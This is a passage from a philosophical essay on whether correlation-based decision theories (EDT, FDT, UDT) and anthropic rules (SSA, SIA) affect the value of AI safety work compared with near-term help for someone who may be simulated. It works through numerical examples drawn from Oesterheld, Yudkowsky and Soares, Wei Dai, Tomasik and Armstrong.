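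How much a choice reveals about other people's choices also depends on the reasons behind it. A person who acts only because of some consideration learns nothing about people who have never thought of it or do not care about it. Someone who takes up safety work because of the correlation argument gains evidence about originals who found the same argument persuasive, but little about an original who did safety work because a friend offered her a job. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Carlsmith similarly suggests that people ask how much their own action, taken for a particular reason, would change their minds about someone else's behaviour. He thinks the answer in everyday cases is often "not very much".

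Oesterheld doubts that only near-exact copies are correlated, since very different minds could reason by the same decision theory, but he grants that nobody has a precise account of which decisions are correlated. His argument needs only weak correlations. If one person's cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by 1 percentage point, she can expect ten million more cooperators. The example here has only one original, so a weak correlation isn't multiplied across many people, but it can still matter. At an *r* of 0.01, safety work is worth about 110 units, eleven times its causal value. If a large universe contains many original civilizations, each with someone who reasons in a similar way, the weak correlations would add up as Oesterheld describes.

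Correlations could also be negative, so that one person doing safety work makes it less likely that the other does. Oesterheld finds this implausible as a general rule. Someone who learned that a randomly chosen stranger had cooperated would raise her estimate of how many people cooperate, if she changed it at all. Mathematics also limits how negative the correlations across a group can be. If Anna always does the opposite of Bella, and Bella the opposite of Clara, then Anna and Clara always agree. Oesterheld derives a lower bound on the average covariance in a group of *n* people, which implies that if every pair has the same correlation *r*, then *r* cannot fall below −1/(*n* − 1). With 1,000 people the limit is −1/999, which makes the value of safety work 10 − 10 = 0. Under this assumption, negative correlation can cancel the value of safety work but cannot make it harmful, whereas positive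 correlation can raise it to 10,000. One unusual relationship could still be strongly negative, for example if simulators deliberately gave people the opposite inclinations to their originals.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

Many people will remain unsure which theory is right. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. MacAskill and colleagues argue that even an altruist who leans strongly towards CDT should usually act as EDT recommends. Their premises are that she should give EDT at least some credence, that correlated choosers raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT, and that an uncertain person should hedge by giving more weight to the theory with more at stake.

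The main case is a medical version of Newcomb's problem. One box holds one dose of a life-saving cure. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put ten doses in the other box if they expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 9.9 expected lives and taking both is worth 1.1, so 8.8 lives are at stake. Under CDT, taking both saves exactly one more life. Someone with 1 percent credence in EDT and 99 percent in CDT weighs 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and takes both. The stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times as high before she should take only one. They would be that high if 1,025 other people faced similar choices and her taking one box made each of them just one percentage point more likely to do the same. These higher stakes matter only to an altruist, who cares about the patients those other people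 would save.

The case for hedging rests partly on intuition. If the second box might hold a million doses and the first holds a stick of gum, leaving the gum seems sensible even to someone who thinks CDT is probably right. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a book from the future that settles the debate and costs $5. With lives at stake, not buying it seems reckless. Yet each theory's followers would regard the purchase as a waste, since they would do better to act on their own theory immediately. So it seems that a person should sometimes take her uncertainty between theories into account. But she may be equally unsure how to do that. One rival rule is to follow whichever theory she finds most probable. To choose between such rules she needs a higher-order theory, which she may also be uncertain about, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume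 that it has a solution.

Hedging also requires a common scale for the stakes. Finding one is difficult in ethics, because a theory about rights and a theory about welfare assign value to different things. MacAskill and colleagues think it is easier in decision theory. CDT and EDT are theories of how to pursue whatever one values, so the chooser can use the same values for both and compare the resulting differences in expected value. A critic might answer that this scale unfairly favors EDT, because with enough correlated people EDT will nearly always have more at stake.

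MacAskill and colleagues use an "evil twin" case to show that the scale does not favour EDT by definition. A chooser can win money for a good charity in a Newcomb problem, while her twin, who always chooses as she does, plays for half as much and gives his winnings to a charity that undoes the good. The stakes are $10,000 under CDT and only $4,800 under EDT. But such cases are rare, as MacAskill and colleagues say, so EDT's recommendation will still prevail in most cases. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many correlated choosers, on one way of comparing infinite worlds any credence in EDT above zero is enough for it to prevail. Anyone who distrusts tiny probabilities of enormous value has reason to distrust that result too.

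In the simulation example, a person with 1 percent credence in EDT and an *r* of 0.1 would value safety work at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,009, or about 20 units, twice its causal value. With a million people instead of 1,000, the same weighting gives about 10 units, a thousand times the causal value of 0.01. Extra people in the medical case raise the stakes under EDT, whereas extra simulations leave the evidential value of safety work almost unchanged and shrink its causal value. With enough simulations, even a slight credence in EDT therefore accounts for nearly all of the work's expected value.

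## The functional and updateless view: one decision carried out in every copy

A follower of EDT sees the original and her copy as two people who probably choose alike. Followers of functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) see a single decision that a thousand brains carry out. When a simulated person decides whether to do safety work, she is working out what conclusion a certain way of reasoning leads to, and it leads to the same conclusion in the original civilization.

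Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same fact of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence". The term also covers ordinary causal dependence, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's display and would have written a different number if the display had been different. It does not cover coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

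### How a follower of FDT chooses

A follower of FDT facing the choice between safety work and near-term help would go through these steps:

1. She identifies the procedure by which she is deciding and the information she is feeding into it.
2. She supposes that the procedure, given this information, returns "safety work".
3. In her picture of the world, she changes everything that depends on that output and leaves the rest alone.
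4. She works out how good the resulting world is, then does the same for "near-term help".
5. She acts on whichever output gave the better world.

In symbols, she picks the act *a* that maximises

E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

*V* is the value of the outcome, *P* represents her beliefs, *x* is what she has observed, and *G* is a map of what depends on what. The "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting one variable by hand and recalculating only what depends on it. The formula for CDT is nearly the same, but a follower of CDT sets a different variable, her own physical act. She therefore imagines herself choosing differently while everyone who reasons exactly as she does carries on as before. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum itself remains 7336.

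In the example with one original and 999 copies, step 3 changes what all 1,000 people do. If the output is "safety work", the original does safety work and produces 10,000 units, which she would not produce if the output were "near-term help". The chooser's one-in-a-thousand chance of being the original doesn't affect the comparison, because both of the worlds she compares contain the original, whose choice counts once in each.

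With exact copies, EDT gives the same 10,000 units. But FDT gives no weight to the *r* of 0.64 that came from a shared altruistic temperament alone. A different output from her procedure would not change anybody's temperament, so it would not change what the original probably did.

FDT also avoids the objection that a person who knows her own motives learns nothing from her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent in Newcomb's problem who is almost certain that she will take only the closed box and that it is full. She still doesn't take both, because to work out what would happen if she did, she has to suppose that her procedure returned "take both", and then the predictor would have foreseen it and left the box empty. Similarly, a woman who has done safety work for twenty years and has no doubt that she will continue can still compare the world in which her reasoning leads her to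 continue with the world in which it does not.

Certainty of this kind can badly mislead a follower of EDT. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she follows EDT and is nearly sure that she will take the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. A follower of FDT takes the $100, because whether the ray hits doesn't depend on what her procedure returns.

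To gain these advantages, the view needs a stricter version of the correlation argument's second premise. The simulated person and the original must choose alike because they reason alike, not merely tend to choose alike. If a simulated person thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the original decided by the same reasoning and a 40 percent chance that it was in some unrelated way, safety work is worth about 6,000 units to her.

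### Choosing a policy before any observation

UDT grew out of puzzles about copied minds. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, a message to an internet mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2007) imagined that a mad scientist had scanned his brain and imprisoned him in a computer simulation. The scientist rolls a ten-sided die and, if it comes up 0, makes 90 more copies of Dai, which run in parallel. He then asks whether the die came up 0, and all the copies must give the same answer. A correct answer wins financial support for Dai's wife and children outside the simulation.

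Across the ten possible rolls there are 100 prisoners, 91 of them in the case where the die shows 0. A prisoner who reasons about which of the 100 he is will put the probability of a 0 at 91 percent and may be tempted to answer "yes". Dai would answer "no", because that wins support for his family on nine rolls out of ten. The number of copies doesn't affect the result he cares about, so he sees no use in assigning a probability to being any particular prisoner.

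Stathis Papaioannou replied that the puzzle depends on the family not being copied. If the scientist had copied the family along with the prisoner, or if the prize were a selfish one, the number of copies would matter. The same distinction applies in the simulation example, where the long future that safety work protects exists once, like Dai's family, while the people whom near-term help reaches exist again in every simulation.

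Two years later Dai turned this way of thinking into a general theory. *Timeline of decision theory* dates his first post on it, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, to 13 August 2009. Dai asks readers to imagine being a decision algorithm *S*, which receives a string *X* containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output. If *S* returns *Y* on input *X*, every program that calls *S* with that input receives *Y*, and so does any program that calls another routine logically bound to give the same answer. Dai treats the physical world as a large program in which *S* may appear in many places. The algorithm picks the output that gives the best outcome across the whole program.

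The algorithm never discards the possibilities that its observations seem to rule out. Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov introduced in March of the same year, shows why that matters. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. After the coin has landed heads, paying just costs $100. A follower of UDT pays even then. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of both CDT and EDT refuse at that point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

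A follower of UDT still responds to evidence, because her policy can prescribe a different act for every observation. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone draws balls without replacement while an algorithm outputs the chance that the next is red. The best rule is to output the share of red balls among those left, so after one red ball the algorithm should output 4/9, just as an ordinary reasoner would. A follower of UDT acts differently from other people only when her choice in one situation also affects what happens in situations that her evidence has ruled out.

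McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the choice of policy as a formula. A policy *f* assigns an output to every possible input, and its expected utility is

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

The sum runs over all the ways *E* that history might go, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight the algorithm gives to *E* if it implements *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how good *E* is. The algorithm finds the best policy before it receives any input, then looks up the policy's output for whatever input arrives. Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say they too prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies, though it gives different results only in certain problems with several agents. For the simulation argument, we can treat the two theories together from here on.

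If none of the 1,000 people in the example can tell which one she is, they all have the same input, and a policy needs only one entry. The entry "safety work" yields 10,000 units, and nobody has to estimate how likely she is to be the original.

### Regarding oneself as all of one's copies

An early online version of the correlation argument relied on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. It already included the caveat that a simulation might not be faithful enough for the two choices to match.

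In 2010 Dai gave his own advice about ancestor simulations. He thought it a mistake to express uncertainty about which copy one is as a probability. A person should instead consider herself to be all of her copies, simulated and unsimulated, and make decisions for all of them. If she thinks the original's decisions have the most important and far-reaching consequences, she can act mostly as if the original were the only one. (Dai now gives his simulated copies about as much weight.)

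Dai's advice resembles Vassar's advice to act like Napoleon, but in Dai's example the original certainly exists, and the chooser is deciding what the original does. She therefore doesn't need to believe that she is the original. Dai's advice also doesn't involve multiplying a large value by a small probability, as Vassar's does. These differences help defend it against a sceptic who may suspect that both are versions of Pascal's wager, a way of believing whatever makes one's life matter.

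One reason a probability might be the wrong tool here concerns the axiom of independence, a standard assumption behind expected utility. Under this axiom, a person who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* explains that this makes sense when the gamble is over which possible world is real, because what happens in one possible world shouldn't affect what she wants in another. It is less obvious when the "gamble" is over which copy she is, because all the copies are real and the value of what one does may depend on what the others do.

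The other reason is that the number of copies may depend on the choice. If the original neglects safety work and her civilization dies out, nobody will be around to simulate her. The share of people who are simulated then depends partly on the decision, so a chooser can't settle it before deciding. A follower of UDT avoids this difficulty by evaluating each policy together with the population it produces.

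Probabilities are harder to do without when a choice affects only the chooser. Suppose a machine will give its user a day of pleasure if she is simulated and a day of equally intense pain if she is the original. Someone who puts her chance of being simulated at 999 in 1,000 will switch it on. Someone who regards herself as all of her copies will also switch it on, because she counts 999 days of pleasure and one day of pain. If she cared about the original 2,000 times as much as about any simulated copy, she would leave it off. Dai's approach replaces the question of which copy she is with the question of how much she cares what happens to each one. The second question is easier to answer for safety work, since only the original's work affects the long future.

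### A person with proof that she is simulated

The theories differ most clearly when a simulated person learns that she is simulated. Suppose the simulators show some of the copies conclusive proof that the original could never have received.

Under CDT, safety work is now worth nothing to such a person, because she has lost her small chance of being the original.

Under EDT, safety work is worth 10,000 units times whatever correlation remains after the proof. Some could well remain, because a woman who goes on with safety work after learning that her own world has no long future must be unusually devoted to it, which suggests the original was too. If the remaining *r* is 0.1, safety work is still worth 1,000 units. But if she already knew how devoted she was, she learns little more about the original by carrying on, and *r* may be close to 0.

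Under FDT and UDT, the proof is a new input to the decision procedure. The original decided without it, so the original's act is the procedure's output when there is no proof, while an informed copy determines the output when there is one. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, an observation changes which output the chooser supposes to be different. In Dai's terms, the chooser can disregard any part of the world where the algorithm never receives this input, provided nothing there is logically tied to its answer. The original's world is such a part, so safety work chosen because of the proof is worth nothing.

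Choosing a policy in advance leads to the same result. Suppose 100 of the 999 copies will receive the proof.

| Policy | Total units |
|---|---|
| Safety work, with or without proof | 10,000 |
| Safety work without proof, near-term help with proof | 10,100 |
| Near-term help, with or without proof | 1,000 |

The second policy is the best, because the informed copies can help people in their own worlds without making the original's future worse. This is consistent with the case of the twin who, as a follower of UDT, sends the million dollars even after reading a note saying that she is the copy. The follower of UDT keeps to the best policy in both cases. The twin sends the money despite the note because it reaches someone in the other room, whereas an informed copy changes what she does because her safety work would reach nobody in the original civilization.

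Much depends on whether the original could have received the same proof. A hoax or a hallucination might convince an unsimulated person that she was simulated. If the original has a probability *p* of seeing something indistinguishable from the proof, safety work chosen in response is worth 10,000*p* units, while near-term help is worth about 1 unit for each copy who sees the proof. Safety work remains the better response if *p* is above about 1 percent when 100 copies see the proof, or above about 10 percent when all 999 do.

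Most of the evidence that people actually have is far from such a proof. Bostrom's argument, the apparent importance of the present century and the occasional strange coincidence could all have reached the original as well, provided that the simulation follows her history. A person who has only this kind of evidence is still in the position where nobody can tell which copy she is. Here is what safety work is worth in each position, assuming for FDT and UDT that everyone runs the same procedure:

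| | Nobody can tell which copy she is | She has proof that the original could never receive |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 10 | 0 |
| EDT | 10 + 9,990*r* | 10,000 times the remaining *r* |
| FDT and UDT | 10,000 | 0 |

The correlation argument is strongest for someone who cannot tell which copy she is. If she knows for certain that she is simulated, the functional and updateless versions fail completely, and only the evidential version might still apply.

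One group of objections to these theories matters less here than elsewhere. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and the first holds $1,000. The predictor puts a million dollars in the second only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. A follower of FDT who sees two full boxes leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this choice on the grounds that people who reason this way nearly always find the second box full. They add that they have not managed to construct a fair problem, meaning one whose outcome depends only on what the agent does in it, where FDT loses to a rival. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that this is the wrong test, and that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though most people who take both leave with only $1,000.

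As a possible compromise, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests regarding such choices as cooperation with one's past self. The agent who leaves the $1,000 is following a plan she would have wanted to make earlier. This makes the advice easier to accept, but it fits simulations less well, since the original is a different person, not an earlier stage of the copy. In any case, a simulated person who doesn't know what the original did isn't looking at a full box, so she can accept the correlation argument without acting against what she sees.

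### Supposing that a fixed procedure does something else

A more serious objection applies even when nobody can tell which copy she is. If a deterministic procedure in fact returns "safety work" on a certain input, then its returning "near-term help" on that input is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 3159. Yet step 2 requires the chooser to suppose that it does return "near-term help". Philosophers call a supposition like this a counterpossible, and there is no agreed account of what would follow from one.

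Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that its formula works only if someone supplies the map *G*, which records how changing a logical fact would change everything else. Pearl has shown how to discover causal maps by observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for logical ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Dai likewise assumes that his algorithm contains a "mathematical intuition" that produces beliefs about what follows from each output, and leaves its workings to later research.

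Yudkowsky and Soares show that in Newcomb's problem it doesn't help to suppose that the chooser had a different procedure, even though that supposition involves no contradiction in itself. The predictor studied her real procedure, so to keep the prediction in line with her act, she would have to imagine the predictor foreseeing something that procedure would never do, and the contradiction returns. The supposition wouldn't help with copies either, because imagining that she alone had a different procedure would not change the original's choice.

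Yudkowsky and Soares's better reply is that people reason about impossible things all the time. Mathematicians ask what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. A person who is still deliberating is in much the same position, because she doesn't yet know which output is the impossible one. The reply is weaker for someone who already knows what she will choose, and FDT was supposed to work for her too. They also point out that followers of FDT only need answers to narrow questions, such as how a prediction of their act would change if the act were different, and people answer those tolerably well without any theory of counterpossibles.

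The narrow question seems easy for exact copies, because it would be odd if the right account of counterpossibles allowed two identical programs to return different answers to the same input. The lack of such an account is a much bigger problem for copies that are only similar. For them, the map *G* has to show how far a change in one person's reasoning carries over to another's, and nobody knows how to draw it.

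That leads to a second gap, the lack of a rule for when two physical processes count as running the same procedure. Suppose a copy differs from the original in one childhood memory that has no influence on her career. If we describe both brains neuron by neuron, they run different procedures. If we describe them as comparing how much good each option would do and choosing the better one, they run the same procedure, but so do a great many other people. The laws of physics don't favour either description, and the value of a simulated person's safety work may depend on which one she uses.

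Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say what procedures ultimately are. They speak of a shared function to simplify the explanation, and allow that errors or chance weaken the dependence without removing it. Dai's account suggests a more useful answer. Besides routines equivalent to *S*, he considers one that gives the same output as *S* on only some inputs, and another that returns only the first part of *S*'s output. Both differ from *S*, but their results still depend on what *S* returns. So it is enough that a simulated person's answer to this one question is logically tied to the original's, even if the two don't run the same procedure in every respect.

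Some of these links may arise because people believe in them. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, which presents a version of UDT for problems of self-location, describes "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how one's own decision relates to other people's that are true if those people hold them. If the original and her copies all expect one another to settle the matter by the same argument, and each therefore follows it, their decisions are linked. But this only works if the original held the belief too. If she took up safety work without ever having thought about simulations, no such link existed, and a copy who takes up safety work because of the correlation argument would need another reason to think that her decision and the original's are the same decision.

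## Whether correlation restores the priority of safety work over near-term help

Counting correlation makes safety work valuable again for a person who is probably simulated. But if she gives near-term help instead, and the other people in her position choose as she does, they will give near-term help too.

### Correlation multiplies both options

In the example with one original and 999 copies, near-term help produces 1 unit from the chooser herself, whether she is the original or a copy. Under EDT, her choice also makes each of the other 999 people more likely to give near-term help, by the correlation *r*, which adds 999*r* units. Near-term help is therefore worth 1 + 999*r* units, and safety work is worth ten times as much, 10 + 9,990*r*.

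| Correlation *r* | Safety work | Near-term help | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1,009 | 100.9 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 6,004 | 600.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The top row shows what a follower of CDT expects, and the bottom row shows what followers of FDT and UDT expect if everyone runs the same procedure. Correlation raises the advantage of safety work from 9 units to 9,000, but it does not change which option is better.

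With a million people instead of 1,000, a perfect correlation raises the value of safety work from 0.01 units to 10,000, but it also raises the value of near-term help from 1 unit to a million, so near-term help is still a hundred times better. The ratio of safety work's value to near-term help's is always the value of the original's safety work divided by the number of people, as it was on the causal view. Hedging between CDT and EDT doesn't change this ratio, because any weight on EDT increases both values in the same proportion.

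So correlation is an answer to Jenkins, who called long-range planning futile, but not to Hanson, who concluded only that people should care less about the future. All this assumes that *r* is the same for every pair of people and that every simulated person has an original.

### Tomasik's model

Tomasik reached the same result in more general terms in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He measures everything in "sent-years", where one sent-year is the amount of experience in a year of a typical human life, and simpler minds count for less. His model has five quantities:

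- *E* is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term, meaning the next century or two.
- *N* is the amount of experience in everything that an average civilization on the verge of colonizing space will go on to compute. (Here *N* is no longer a number of people.) The average includes civilizations that die out first.
- *T* is how much more it matters to influence a sent-year in the far future than one today. Future digital minds may have more intense experiences, and their designers may have more control over them.
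- *D* is a discount for how much harder it is to help anyone in the far future.
- *F* is the fraction of *N* that goes into detailed simulations of planets on the verge of colonizing space. Hanson's one-night party doesn't count, because most of the people and animals who seem to exist there do not.

Tomasik first calculates as a follower of CDT would. For every real planet with *E* sent-years of experience, there are *NF* sent-years on simulated planets. A person who is equally likely to be anywhere in this total has a probability of being real of

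*P* = *E* / (*E* + *NF*).

If she is real, work aimed at the far future can affect *N* sent-years, each worth *T* times as much as one today, with the discount *D*. If she is simulated, the work achieves nothing. So its expected value is *P* × *N* × *T* × *D*. Near-term help is worth *E* in either case. Dividing the first by the second gives

far-future work / near-term help = *T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*).

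The second calculation counts all of her copies at once. Suppose they make up the same small fraction of the experience on real and simulated planets. The number of real copies is then proportional to *E*, and the number of simulated ones to *NF*. If they all work on the far future, only the real ones achieve anything, and the total is proportional to *E* × *NTD*. If they all give near-term help, they all achieve something, and the total is proportional to (*E* + *NF*) × *E*. Dividing these totals gives the same formula.

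The two methods agree because each counts the copies once. The first divides the value of far-future work by the number of people, real and simulated, per real person, and the second multiplies the value of near-term help by that number. In the example with 1,000 people, *NTD*/*E* is 10,000 and *NF*/*E* is 999, so the ratio is 10,000 / (999 + 1) = 10.

*E*/*N* is extremely small, perhaps below 10^-30. If *F* is much larger than that, the ratio is approximately *T* × *D* / *F*, which does not depend on the size of the future. The same cancellation occurs on the causal view, because a constant *F* makes the number of simulations grow in proportion to the size of the future.

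Tomasik then makes a rough guess at each input:

- For *T* he uses 10^4. Even if only 0.01 percent of the far future's experience were 10^8 times as intense as today's, the average would be about that high.
- For *D* he uses 10^-3. A factor of 0.1 reflects doubt about whether far-future work helps or harms. Someone might be 75 percent confident that a near-term project will do good, but only 53 percent confident about a far-future one. The margin over the chance of doing harm is then 6 percentage points instead of 50. A further factor of 0.01 reflects the risk that later generations, or the AI systems they build, will undo the work.
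- For *F* he uses 10^-6. He supposes that one ten-thousandth of future experience occurs in ancestor simulations of some kind, and that 1 percent of those cover the period just before space colonization.

The result is 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 10^7, so work on the far future is about ten million times better than near-term help. Without simulations, and with *E*/*N* at 10^-30, the same inputs would have made it 10^31 times better. Simulations reduce the advantage by a factor of 10^24 but don't change the ranking. Tomasik thinks the ranking will probably hold up under a more careful analysis, but that it is too early to say so with confidence.

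Tomasik's examples also differ from AI safety work. His near-term example is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. His far-future example is spreading the idea that it is wrong to simulate ecosystems in detail. Ideas can fade or change over many generations, which is one reason his *D* is so low. He grants that people who want to prevent extinction may need a smaller discount, because the effect of preventing extinction does not fade as an idea can. If safety work prevents extinction and avoids the factor of 0.01, the ratio rises to 10^9.

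### How large a fraction goes into simulations

*F* is the hardest input to estimate. Tomasik thinks it could be close to 1 or below 10^-15. If we keep his values for *T* and *D* and take *E*/*N* as 10^-30, the ratio changes with *F* as follows.

| Fraction *F* | Far-future work compared with near-term help |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^31 |
| 10^-20 | 10^21 |
| 10^-10 | 10^11 |
| 10^-6 | 10^7 |
| 10^-3 | 10^4 |
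| 1 | 10 |

Near-term help loses in every row, even the last one, where future civilizations only simulate planets like ours. It loses because Tomasik's *T* and *D* multiply to 10, and *F* cannot exceed 1. Near-term help wins only if *T* × *D* is less than *F*, which could happen if *T* is much lower than he assumes. Tomasik says *T* could be close to 1 if most simulations are for research, or if most future experience is mild and occurs in simple subroutines. With *T* at 1 and *D* still at 10^-3, the two options tie when *F* is 10^-3. The result therefore depends as much on the guess that a small part of the future will be extraordinarily intense as on any assumption about simulations.

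One objection is that *F* should be far below one in a million. If the future contains 10^30 times as much experience as the present period, an *F* of 10^-6 means that civilizations simulate this period 10^24 times for every time it really happens. They would probably learn little from the last few trillion runs. They might also prefer to simulate later stages of history, which contain nearly all experience. Tomasik gives the example of a civilization that runs two long simulations, each a fifth as long as its own history. If the period before space colonization makes up 10^-20 of the experience in those simulations, *F* is about 10^-20. This objection favours safety work, because a smaller *F* increases its advantage over near-term help.

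Tomasik replies that nobody can be confident that *F* is so small. Someone who is 99 percent sure that *F* is practically zero, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is 10^-4, gets an average *F* of 10^-6, the value he used. He also expects a few long simulations and a great many short ones, since the running times of computer processes and the lifespans of companies follow that pattern. A long simulation might contain civilizations that run short simulations of their own. A simulator who wants to study a particular period has a reason to stop soon after it, because accumulating errors make the simulated history drift away from the real one.

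Long simulations would also give some value to safety work done inside them. But a civilization can't simulate more experience than it can compute, and Tomasik guesses that simulated far futures would amount to about a hundredth of the real one. Leaving out long simulations therefore makes little difference to the value of far-future work.

Some kinds of near-term help could change how many simulations are run. Tomasik worries that reducing wildlife lowers the computing power needed for each simulated Earth, since the simulators have fewer animal brains to compute. If a 10 percent cut in wildlife led them to run 10 percent more Earths, it would prevent hardly any suffering. He doubts the increase would be that large, because weather and other things that feel nothing also use computing power, and researchers who already have enough simulations may use the freed computing power for something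 else. The problem doesn't arise for help that improves existing lives without reducing their number.

### If there may be no simulations at all

A follower of CDT might object to averaging over possible values of *F*, though doing so seems harmless. Tomasik has heard others defend far-future work with an argument like Vassar's advice to act like Napoleon. They argue that there is always a chance that we are not simulated, and that only far-future work could then have an astronomical impact. Tomasik answers that this argument works only for someone who thinks of herself as a single copy. If her reasoning determines what all her copies do, near-term help might have an astronomical impact too.

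We can extend the example to see how much this disagreement matters. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that no simulations exist, so the original is the only person facing the choice, and a 10 percent chance that 999 exact copies exist as well. The chooser can't tell which case she is in, and what she should believe depends on her rule for self-location. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines the two main candidates roughly as follows.

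Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person gives each possible world the same probability an outsider would. Within each world, she treats herself as a random pick from that world's members of her "reference class", the group she counts as being like herself. If this class contains only the original and her copies, the chance that no simulations exist stays at 0.9, so her chance of being the original is 0.9 + 0.1/1,000 = 0.9001.

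Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person treats herself as a random pick from all the people who might exist, so a world with a thousand people in her position gets a thousand times the weight of a world with one. The case without simulations has a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the case with simulations 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The original accounts for 0.9 of the first weight and 0.1 of the second, so her chance of being the original is 1 in 100.9, or about 1 percent. Thomas weighted the possible cases in the same way when estimating the odds of being simulated.

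For a follower of CDT, near-term help is worth 1 unit under both SSA and SIA. Safety work is worth 10,000 units times her chance of being the original, so it is worth 9,001 units under SSA and about 99 under SIA.

For a follower of EDT whose copies are exact, safety work is worth 10,000 units under both SSA and SIA, because the original exists in both cases and chooses as she does. The value of near-term help depends on how many people she expects to give it, which under SSA is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9. Under SIA, she is about 99 percent sure that the simulations exist, so she expects about 991 people to give it.

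| Safety work divided by near-term help | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 9,001 | 99 |
| EDT with exact copies | 99 | 10 |

If the simulations were certain to exist, every cell in this table would be 10. Because their existence is uncertain, the theories no longer agree, and correlation now reduces the lead of safety work under both rules. Under SSA, even an *r* of 0.1 lowers the ratio from 9,001 to about 830. With or without copies, the original either does safety work or neglects it, but near-term help does far more good if there are copies who give it together.

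These differences arise only if the uncertainty concerns the universe as a whole, for instance because nobody knows whether a computer can be conscious. Suppose instead that the universe contains many civilizations, and that 90 percent of them run no simulations while 10 percent run 999 each. For every ten originals there are then 999 copies. If all of them do safety work, they produce 100,000 units, and if all of them give near-term help, they produce 1,009. Safety work therefore produces about 99 times as much, and both decision theories give this ratio under both rules. Tomasik models a large universe of this kind, so his two calculations agree even though some civilizations in it run no simulations.

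### Why two of the combinations agree

Armstrong explains the pattern with the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle about self-location. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes once, on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget the first waking. When she wakes, the probability that the coin landed tails is 1/2 under SSA, since she always knew that she would wake at least once, and 2/3 under SIA, since two of the three possible wakings follow tails.

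Armstrong turns this into a decision by having someone offer Beauty, at each waking, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. A follower of CDT who uses SIA will pay up to £2/3 for it, because she thinks tails has a probability of 2/3. A follower of EDT who uses SSA thinks tails has a probability of only 1/2, but she reasons that if it was tails, she will buy the coupon twice. At a price of *x*, she expects to make 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*, which is positive as long as *x* is below 2/3, so she will also pay up to £2/3. Armstrong observes that these two combinations generally lead to the same decisions, so nobody could tell from Beauty's behaviour alone which one she follows.

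The other two combinations give different prices. CDT with SSA gives £1/2, because the second waking never enters the calculation. EDT with SIA gives £4/5, because the second waking both makes tails more likely and doubles what Beauty wins if the coin landed tails. Critics call this double counting. The 999 possible copies have the same effect in the simulation example. Under EDT with SIA, they raise the probability of simulations from 10 percent to 99 percent and multiply the value of near-term help in that case by a thousand.

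Armstrong avoids the problem by not assigning probabilities to being a particular person. In anthropic decision theory, his version of UDT, an agent identifies the decisions linked to her own, chooses as if she controlled all of them, and gives each possible world the probability an outsider would give it. Before falling asleep, a Beauty who cares about total winnings would want her later selves to pay up to £2/3, so they will pay up to that amount. In the simulation example, this method gives 10,000 units for safety work and 100.9 for near-term help, a ratio of 99.

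EDT and SIA can also give a ratio of 99. Armstrong notes that the decision depends on how much responsibility a person takes for what she and her copies do together. If each of a thousand people claims only a thousandth of their joint achievement, the copies no longer count twice, and the ratio returns from 10 to 99.

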